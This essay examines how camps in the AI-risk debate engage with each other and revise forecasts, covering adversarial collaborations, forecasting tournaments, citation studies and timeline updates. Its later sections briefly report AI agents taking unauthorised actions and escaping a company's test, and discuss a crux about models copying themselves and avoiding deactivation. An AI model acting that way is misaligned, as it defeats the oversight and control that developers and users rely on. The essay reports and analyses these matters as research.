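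A gap that looks smaller because the question is broader does not mean anyone has changed their mind. The comparison does show where evidence would help, since much of the disagreement over this century is about how fast things will happen. Even on that, people would interpret the evidence differently. The organisers asked what participants would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. This resembles the case of the neighbours with the inspector's report, except that here people within each group disagree.

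### What has happened since 2023

Finding out whether the gap has narrowed since would require asking the same people the same question again. Comparing different studies can give a badly wrong answer. In 2022 the medians for AI experts and superforecasters were 2.6 points apart, and in 2023 the two groups began 24.9 points apart. The second gap was nearly ten times larger because the institute had chosen the 2023 participants for their strong disagreement and had widened the question from extinction to existential catastrophe.

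The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences over a longer period. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Their forecasts of dates were less stable. In 2022 the respondents together gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 that date moved up to 2047.

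The median estimate of the probability of catastrophe stayed at 5 per cent while the date moved by 13 years. This does not show that the gap between respondents stayed the same, because the median would still be 5 per cent if the more worried half had all doubled their estimates and the less worried half had all cut theirs. The respondents also differ from one survey to the next.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that surveys the same experts repeatedly over several years, which avoids that last problem. Many of its questions are about how quickly AI will improve and spread, and the members may come to agree about that while still disagreeing about the danger. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outdo people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent,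 yet their estimates of the chance of catastrophe were still 20 percentage points apart at the end of the study.

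## Engagement with the other side's strongest work

By the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI, the participants could summarise each other's arguments, but their forecasts had hardly changed. An observer might be encouraged that they had listened, or discouraged that it had made so little difference.

A camp engages with its opponents' strongest work when it states their best argument in a form they accept, answers that version, and changes something in its own work as a result. Dropping an overstatement or running a new experiment would count, even if the camp's conclusion stays the same.

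In 1871 the zoologist St George Mivart objected that natural selection could not explain the early stages of useful organs, since a rudimentary wing is no good for flying. Darwin kept his theory but strengthened his defence of it by adding a chapter to the next edition of *On the Origin of Species*. He quoted the objection in Mivart's own words and answered it with examples such as the beaks of ducks and geese, in which every stage between a plain edge and a fine sieve is useful to some living bird.

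Civility isn't a reliable sign of engagement. Darwin and Mivart engaged with each other's arguments but ended on bad terms, while other people can be polite for years without discussing the point on which they differ.

In a public debate, attacking the opponent's weakest argument is a good way to win votes, and nobody has to revise anything afterwards. In June 2023, for example, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. The audience voted before and after.

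An author can also cite opponents to avoid engaging with their arguments. If she writes that "some have disagreed" and lists five papers, she shows only that she knows the papers exist.

### Longino's four conditions

Rolin and Wray wanted to add a duty to answer criticism to Solomon's account of good dissent. The philosopher Helen Longino had already worked out what a community needs if criticism is to improve its beliefs. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she gives four conditions:

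1. The community has recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and treats criticism as seriously as original research.
2. There is uptake, which means that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism and that it does more than tolerate dissenters.
3. Critics and defenders share some public standards, so that a critic can show why an objection matters by the defenders' own lights.
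4. Members have tempered equality of intellectual authority. Everyone qualified gets a hearing, and nobody wins through money or position, but the community may give more weight to people who know more.

The marker corresponds to uptake, but it also requires critics and defenders to restate each other's views accurately. The other three conditions help explain why uptake fails. For example, when conference organisers rejected Warren and Marshall's work on ulcers in 1983, the two lost a venue before anyone could answer them.

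### Three ways to measure engagement

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test". Someone writes a defence of a view she rejects, and people who hold the view try to tell it apart from defences by believers. If they can't, she passes. The test is hard to cheat because her opponents do the judging, but it covers only the first part of the marker, since she could describe a view perfectly without ever answering it.

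Citation patterns are easier to collect and can cover a whole field, but counting citations doesn't show what researchers said about the work they cited. Joint studies come closest to testing all three parts, because the researchers have to agree on what each theory predicts before they begin. However, these studies include only people who are willing to take part.

### The salt controversy

Eating a lot of salt raises blood pressure, but researchers disagree about whether whole populations should eat less of it. Supporters of universal reduction expect fewer strokes and heart attacks. Opponents think very low intake is also harmful, which might cancel the benefit. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, collected 269 reports on the question published between 1978 and 2014. They judged that 54 per cent supported the claim that universal reduction is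 beneficial, 33 per cent contradicted it and 13 per cent were inconclusive. They then mapped the 2,156 citations between the reports.

The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high if the two had reached the same conclusion, after allowing for the reports' age, type and journal. This bias is milder than it sounds, since a report with a 10 per cent chance of citing a given paper from the other side would have about a 14 per cent chance of citing a comparable paper from its own. Each side evidently knew the other's work, but Trinquart and colleagues did not record whether authors cited a paper to use it or attack it.

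Co-authorship was more sharply divided. About five in six co-authorships were within a group, which gave the network a score of −0.67 on a scale from −1 (people write only with their own side) to +1 (only with others). The method produces some of this division, because the researchers inferred each author's position from the reports they had signed, and co-authors sign the same reports.

The systematic reviews provide stronger evidence of a failure to engage. Such a review is meant to gather the relevant studies by explicit rules, whatever their findings. Ten reviews used 48 original studies between them, but if one review included a study, the chance that another also did was only 27 per cent. For randomised trials it was 15 per cent. Reviews that favoured salt reduction included 44 per cent of the supportive studies, while other reviews included 23 per cent. Reviews that concluded against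 it included 42 per cent of the contradictory studies, compared with 14 per cent in the rest.

This doesn't prove that reviewers chose studies to fit their opinions. Some studies covered only patients with heart failure, so reviewers had legitimate reasons to differ over which to include, and anyone who includes more supportive studies is likely to reach a supportive conclusion. Even so, the two sides were arguing about different bodies of evidence. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* describes a similar pattern in research on low-fat diets and heart disease, where people seemed to disagree because they had selected different evidence, not because they held different theories about the same evidence.

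Bruce Neal, who chairs the Australian division of a group that campaigns for salt reduction, accepts that citation is polarised. In *The salt wars described but not explained* (Neal, 2016), he objects that nobody assessed the quality of the research. He points out that polarised debate about climate change did not mean the science was uncertain. He is right that a camp need not cite bad papers, which is why the marker refers to the other side's strongest work. But the split in this field was not simply between good studies and vocal critics. O'Donnell (2016) noted that 60 per cent of the original studies were contradictory or inconclusive, while 73 per cent of the guidelines and 60 per cent of the commentaries supported reduction. These counts don't measure the quality of the studies, but a guideline that goes against most of the original studies should at least explain why.

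Ioannidis (2016) describes two ways believers in a medical claim avoid contrary trials. Some supporters of beta-carotene kept citing the original claim without mentioning the trials. Supporters of vitamin E cited the trials against it but kept finding faults in them. A count of citations would reveal only the first kind of avoidance.

### What former adversaries thought of working together

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. Of these, 27 said they would do it again, though nine of the 27 would want the right opponent or question. Most thought the result was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse.

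The projects took more effort than ordinary ones, mainly because the two sides had to agree on definitions and methods at the start. Asked about personal conflict, participants most often said there had been none. One had found the usual sequence of article, comment and reply "much more confrontational, much less constructive". A neutral arbiter said that the opposing teams, working separately, would have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory results. Many participants also became more sceptical of their own field's literature after seeing how easily an experimenter can design a study to support an argument.

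So the effort was worth it for those who finished, but the people most likely to regret such a project are those who abandoned one, and none of them replied. The participants also judged their own theories more favourably than their opponents'. Five complained that their adversary had not changed position enough, and no one said that the results had favoured the other side.

### An exchange about AI as normal technology

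*AI as Normal Technology* and the AI Futures Project's reply to it make a good test because both groups wrote at length and each credits the other with good faith. The AI Futures Project quotes long passages of the essay before answering them, and argues against six of its theses. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to some of those theses in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, but declined to answer point by point.

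| Thesis | Objection | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| People will adopt advanced AI slowly | The boldest users set the pace, and doctors and lawyers already use chatbots | Answered: much of that use is light or low-risk |
| Learning in the real world limits the speed of progress | Teenagers learn to drive in months, so machines need not take decades | Passed over |
| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | Nothing puts the ceiling at the best human performance | Answered: the objection misreads the thesis |
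| Control is enough without alignment | It works at first, then fails against much more capable systems | Restated without a new argument |
| Speculative risks deserve less weight | Other risks that the essay takes seriously are just as speculative | Passed over |
| We need not prepare for what lies beyond the foreseeable future | If the danger is decades away, it will fall on our children | Restated without a new argument |

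The argument about adoption went best. Alexander and his colleagues cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied with an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor had blamed a cognitive bias for the widespread feeling that AI is spreading very fast. They don't say that their critics persuaded them, but they now think this was largely wrong, because new abilities reach users at once even if habits change slowly.

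Narayanan and Kapoor make a larger concession in a footnote to the guide, writing that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They say in the main text that self-improvement is not a crux for them. But if achieving it would make them less confident in their thesis, it is a crux in the sense used here, though perhaps a minor one.

Alexander and his colleagues also concede that control might work indefinitely if AI remained weak, and that forecasting was a well-chosen example of a skill in which people may already be near the limit.

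The best argument to go unanswered was about speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They added that estimates of it have no basis like the accident records behind car insurance. The AI Futures Project replied that estimates of nuclear war, which their essay treats as a different kind of risk, are hardly firmer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. There is also no precise model of how AI might erode social trust, yet the essay takes that harm seriously.

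This objection is strong because it assumes nothing about future AI. The charge is that Narayanan and Kapoor demand a kind of evidence for one risk that they don't demand for others. They might answer that people can already observe AI's effects on trust, but the guide doesn't discuss this. The guide also doesn't address a complaint of misrepresentation. The essay described a policy of restricting open-source AI in order to contain superintelligence, and Alexander's group replied that almost nobody in AI safety wants to ban open-source models while leaving corporate ones alone.

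The two groups don't share all the public standards Longino calls for, since they disagree about when a probability is good enough to guide policy. Exchanging essays may also be a poor way to discover this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations and had held eight to ten of them in a year. They say people can ask stupid questions in private if someone edits the recording before publication. The two groups' later joint statement is better evidence of engagement than either side's rebuttals.

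### An exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, objected in her review that their case depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, she argued, researchers can learn from weaker systems before they face dangerous ones. Max Harms, a researcher at Soares's institute, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't need a sudden leap, because however slowly AI improves, some system will be the first able to overpower humanity, and safety methods that people could test only on weaker systems will have to work on it.

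Harms answered an important objection, but he and Collier did not agree on what the book's argument was. They still disagree about how far lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and researchers can at least begin to study that by comparing successive models.

### Who knows the arguments

Most people who work on AI have never taken part in an exchange like these. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI researchers and engineers how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

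| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
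| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

(The survey's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had *heard of* instrumental convergence, which is a mistake.)

People less familiar with these ideas tended to worry less. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

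The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Respondents may know the idea without knowing its name, since 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

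Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news story about AI. None produced a significant change of opinion, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The sceptics in the 2023 study discussed the arguments for weeks and still hardly changed their views, which can't be explained by unfamiliarity with the arguments.

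Field also did not ask whether safety researchers could state the sceptics' best arguments. He found that they knew somewhat less than other respondents about technical topics in machine learning, but the survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded it.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship among researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. They define safety research as work on problems such as misaligned goals, loss of control and robustness, and ethics research as work on fairness, accountability and present harms. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community.

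That makes the two communities look more separate than they are. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had published work that touched on both subjects. The published percentages fit together exactly if Roytburg and Miller left out every collaboration that involved one of these authors. If so, the 83.1 per cent describes only people who had published on just one of the subjects.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people hold the communities together is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so it mostly reflects how co-authorship networks are built. A better sign of separation is that 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, moderately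 below the 21.5 per cent that random labels would give.

None of this directly measures engagement between the concerned and sceptical camps, because an ethics researcher may fear extinction, a safety researcher may think it very unlikely, and people read, cite and answer others with whom they never write papers. The study does bear on one factual dispute between the camps. Alexander and his colleagues say that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one, whereas Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. Both could be right, because Roytburg and Miller define safety much more broadly. The two camps would need to agree on what counts as a safety paper before using either figure against each other.

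### Complaints from both camps

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called warnings of extinction fearmongering and suggested that they served technology companies by drawing attention away from real problems. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species. The editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the concerns of scientists such as Stuart Russell with that much confidence.

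Price's complaint is fair, since questioning someone's motives doesn't answer their argument. But an editorial is hardly the sceptics' strongest work, so its faults don't count for much against the sceptical camp. Price grants that there are major figures on both sides and puts the burden of proof on those who would set the concern aside. That makes sense for deciding whether to take precautions, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the probability of catastrophe. For that, the concerned camp has to answer objections as carefully as it expects others to answer its arguments.

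Sceptics have a similar complaint, though it is more about being misread than being ignored. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us", although it quotes them at length. They write that an author will seem clueless if a critic separates a statement from its premises and definitions and reads it through his own worldview. Their example is Alexander's argument from evolution about the limits of human ability, which they think ignores a whole section of their essay.

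### Engagement that changes nobody's mind

The marker requires a change in the work as well as an accurate restatement and an answer, because two camps could exchange perfect summaries for decades and remain in a stalemate. Nobody has to change their mind, though. A camp can change what it claims or tests while its credence stays the same, as Darwin did, and sometimes the evidence gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

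Parties to a dispute revise their credences more easily when they can run an experiment. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a collaboration between researchers who disagreed about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. They tested whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. The two camps used language models to set out their competing claims and suggest experiments, then refined the designs themselves and preregistered two studies. Participants overestimated more in that case, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The people who discussed AI catastrophe in 2023 had no comparable experiment to run, so their failure to converge is weak evidence that they had not engaged.

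Explaining the basic arguments again to the sceptics among them is unlikely to help. The time would be better spent looking for a test.

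## Changing one's mind after surprises

A test helps settle a dispute only if people respond to the result. The fourth marker is that when something happens that a camp had called unlikely, its members change their credences in the direction, and by roughly the amount, that their earlier statements imply.

Suppose a historian is 80 per cent confident in her theory of how dictatorships end. She says that a free election next year has a 10 per cent chance if her theory is right and a 40 per cent chance if her rival's is. If the election takes place, it favours the rival theory by a likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds should fall from 4:1 to even and her confidence from 80 to 50 per cent. If she lowers her confidence only to 75 per cent, she has moved 5 of the 30 points that her own figures require, and an observer can work this out without knowing anything about dictatorships.

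Credences also change for other reasons. They can drift as time passes. If someone thinks an event is equally likely to happen in any month, her median date for it becomes a year later with every year that passes without it, even though nothing surprising has happened. People also follow their peers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for artificial general intelligence from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected it sooner. And a camp may replace the question it got wrong with a similar one that it can still get right.

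### How a research programme absorbs a surprise

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it unrealistic to expect scientists to drop a theory after one failed prediction. In 1970 he described science as a competition between *research programmes*. Each has a *hard core* of claims that its members won't give up and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For Newton's followers, the hard core included the laws of motion and gravity, and the belt included the list of known planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that there was another planet.

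Lakatos accepted such adjustments when they led to new predictions. He called a programme *theoretically progressive* if changes to its belt did this, *empirically progressive* if some of the predictions also came true, and *degenerating* if the changes only explained away failures. Le Verrier's adjustment for Uranus was progressive in both senses because astronomers found Neptune near where he predicted. His proposal of Vulcan was only theoretically progressive.

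It is hard to say how long a programme can go without a success before it counts as degenerating. Lakatos required only occasional successes and denied that anyone could judge a programme instantly. Paul Feyerabend pointed out that a programme's defenders could then always ask, "why not wait a bit longer?"

Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third, neutral state for programmes that are doing good work but can't get new evidence for reasons beyond their control. He has fundamental physics in mind, where the decisive experiments may be too difficult or too expensive. A programme is *stagnant* if it meets four criteria:

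1. It has gone without empirical success for longer than its own field considers normal.
2. No rival programme is making progress.
3. The obstacle is a limit on what people can build, afford or perhaps understand. A false theory or a badly posed question doesn't count.
4. The problem is too important to abandon.

The proposal gives patient scientists a better defence than Lakatos did, but its criteria are hard to apply. The first has no fixed time limit, though Branahl suggests a cautious one, the remaining lifetime of those who proposed the theory. The third makes excuses easy, since the members of a degenerating programme will also blame their equipment. For the fourth, Branahl treats generous funding and plenty of young researchers as signs of importance, but a mistaken idea can also attract both if it is fashionable.

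A single programme can stagnate, whereas a stalemate involves at least two camps. Nobody can test claims about superhuman AI on systems that don't exist yet, but researchers are already testing related claims on weaker systems, so the concerned camp doesn't meet the first criterion for stagnation. It wouldn't meet the second either if the sceptics' predictions were succeeding. Neither camp can therefore blame a series of failed predictions on a lack of evidence.

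### How far political experts moved

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 284 experts on politics and economics. Tetlock later worked on both the 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration. He asked some of the experts for the same figures the historian gave: how confident they were in their own view, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he asked again how confident they were in their own view.

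Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and expect exceptions. When events contradicted their predictions, foxes changed their minds about three-fifths as much as their earlier answers required, and hedgehogs about one-fifth as much. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. Both groups came closer to the required amount when events matched their predictions.

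The experts who were wrong used seven main defences:

- The conditions for the prediction were never met.
- Something unforeseeable interfered.
- The predicted outcome almost happened.
- It hasn't happened yet, but it will.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast.
- The mistake was the right one to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

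Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could defend their forecast by pointing out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. Such defences are sometimes true, but experts who had been right rarely applied that kind of argument to their own forecasts, although they could have been lucky too. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they really had.

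The defence that a prediction was wrong only about timing deserves particular suspicion in a dispute about AI, because people who expect a catastrophe and people who expect progress to stall can both keep moving the predicted date later.

### The 2022 forecasts, scored in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been answered. Four of them were about AI performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

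| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
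| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters were more surprised every time. The numbers in the last column are likelihood ratios. Multiplying them gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, which is far too high because the four outcomes are closely related. Anyone who expected AI to improve quickly at mathematics probably expected it to improve at exams as well. If the four results amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio may be no more than 3 or 4, which still supports the claim that the experts foresaw AI progress better.

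Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that the experts were better forecasters in general. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

The experts may also just have been more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, since their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount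 was 0.01 million. The climate experts were presumably not the same people as the AI experts, but people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it.

The experts' success does even less to support their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their beliefs about long-range risks. The four results are mainly evidence about the first step of the argument, that very capable AI will arrive. By 2023 the median sceptic already gave this a 90 per cent chance of happening by 2100, and raising that to 100 would increase the product of the four steps' probabilities by only a ninth. If very capable AI arrives decades earlier than the sceptics expected, there will be more time before 2100 for something to go wrong, and that might matter more. But the results don't show what such a system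 would aim for, or whether safeguards would hold.

Because the forecasts date from 2022, the scores show who was surprised but not who then changed their mind. One of the next questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, should be more informative. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

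### The dates in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland have published more of their revisions than almost anyone else in the dispute. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates they have forecast for artificial general intelligence since 2018, often with reasons. Their definition of it is almost the same as that of strong AGI. They also forecast an earlier milestone, the *automated coder*, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

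| | Kokotajlo, strong AGI | Lifland, strong AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

(The April 2026 dates for strong AGI follow from the statement that both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.)

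The clearest response to a surprise came in July 2022, when Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that surprised the tournament's participants. He moved his median from 2060 to 2050.

Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland had found errors in the group's forecasting model, and METR had run an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Kokotajlo had accepted an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmark scores and real work, and he suspected that a slowdown in the gains from training larger models had made him more receptive to it. His median moved by about two and a half years in the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026, so the passage of time alone can't explain the change.

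The dates then moved earlier, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes mainly to faster progress in programming. METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo had thought that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months, but new data persuaded him that they were doubling about every four months.

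He had also thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 per cent reliability, but he reduced this to one year after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so about a third of his year-and-a-half revision came from changing the requirement. The change may well be right, but time horizons don't measure how long a task an automated coder must be able to finish, so this part of the revision rested largely on his impression of one model.

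In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added a method that is easier to check. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. If an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about four and a quarter doublings and gives a date of mid-2028. On the same assumptions, programmers should be working at three times their unaided speed in January 2027 and five times by June.

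In Lakatos's terms, this change is theoretically progressive. Whether it is also empirically progressive will depend on measurements that people can agree on, and current measurements differ widely. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about four times, while METR found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low.

The same update also changed the question being forecast. The forecasts now assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, so if governments slowed them down, that would not count against the predicted dates. Lifland and his colleagues explain that they had not thought much about this before and that some of them had already been forecasting on that assumption. The new question is sensible, but anyone scoring the forecasts later will have to allow for the change.

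Overall, Kokotajlo and Lifland do well on this marker. They have moved their forecast dates both earlier and later, usually for reasons connected with new evidence, and they publish the dates often enough for others to check. It is harder to judge whether they moved them by the right amount, because they didn't say in advance how much each result would shift their dates.

### Other revisions

The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, changed his mind about AI agents within two months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, recalls that in October 2025 Karpathy called agents slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. After trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He had changed his mind about how useful agents are for programming, which someone could do without becoming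 more worried about extinction.

In July 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, went through the year's evidence and said how each item had changed his expectations. He counted five reasons to expect artificial general intelligence sooner, including useful agents and the AI companies' revenue, and one reason to expect it later, which was that AI still managed shops and cafés badly. He called AI's success on a famous geometry problem ambiguous. METR's time horizons did not change his expectations at all, because they had grown as fast as he expected. Although few people seem to manage it, this is the right response to an impressive result that one has already predicted.

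In January he had said he would be shocked if AI research were fully automated in 2027, and that it would begin to seem plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July he moved both judgements forward by about a year. He also partly withdrew his earlier argument that AI might become uneconomic because much of its recent progress came from letting models compute for longer. A later analysis found that, on METR's tasks, successful AI work still cost only about 3 per cent as much as human work.

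Wiblin's categories are vague, but listeners can use them to compare what he says now with what he said before. In January he also asked whether the swings in opinion during 2025 came more from mood than from evidence. It is fair to ask the same about 2026, since many of the people he follows changed their views about as much as he did.

The Olympiad result also tested forecasts by Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two members of the concerned camp who had been arguing about whether AI would advance gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden leaps. In early 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent, so the result favoured Yudkowsky by a ratio of at least 2. In March 2026 Christiano wrote that AI was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations from 2019 and 2021, which presumably means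 it had moved faster than in nine out of ten of the futures he had considered. He now thought a relatively fast takeoff could start very soon. He had revised his view substantially in the direction the surprise implied, although one medal can't have been the main reason.

### What leading sceptics kept

LeCun made an unusually definite prediction in January 2022. He told the interviewer Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. LeCun still thinks they are a dead end. The table was only an example, so he could accept that the prediction failed and still hold his core claim, that intelligence requires a model of the physical world. But he had said that models would "never" learn this, so replacing the example with a better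 one is not an adequate response.

His response to the break-in at Hugging Face is harder to judge because he had not said beforehand how likely such an incident was.

In December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, bet Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Easy and very hard tasks count equally, so Marcus could win even if AI had become extremely capable. But if he loses, he can't easily deny it.

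Narayanan and Kapoor had less to revise when benchmark scores rose in 2026, because their joint statement in Asterisk had already allowed for much higher scores. They think these benchmarks have poor *construct validity*, meaning that the tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A model that fixes bugs better than any person on a benchmark may still be unable to replace a software engineer.

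The unauthorised actions by AI agents are more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. The joint statement warned that AI systems would remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, so they can say they expected some agents to misbehave. But they had also played down how hard AI is to control, and a leading company failed to keep its agents inside a test. They could reply that the company neglected known precautions. For that to be more than an excuse, they would need to say which precautions would have been enough, so that others could test those precautions.

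The collaborators' own experiment with AI research agents also surprised most of them, because they had underestimated the agents' engineering skill. But the agents still wrote bad papers, so the result gave Narayanan little reason to reconsider his doubts about a self-improving loop.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or stopped being useful, though they think it could still help if strong AGI came more gradually. This is a real commitment, but little that could happen before then would require them to revise their view. People can easily mistake a view that rules out few events for a successful one, because it seldom needs revising.

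### Has the main crux come true?

The participants in the 2023 study said in advance how much they would change their minds. The strongest crux the two groups shared was about what METR would find. In the longer of its two versions, METR or a project with similar aims has to conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting.

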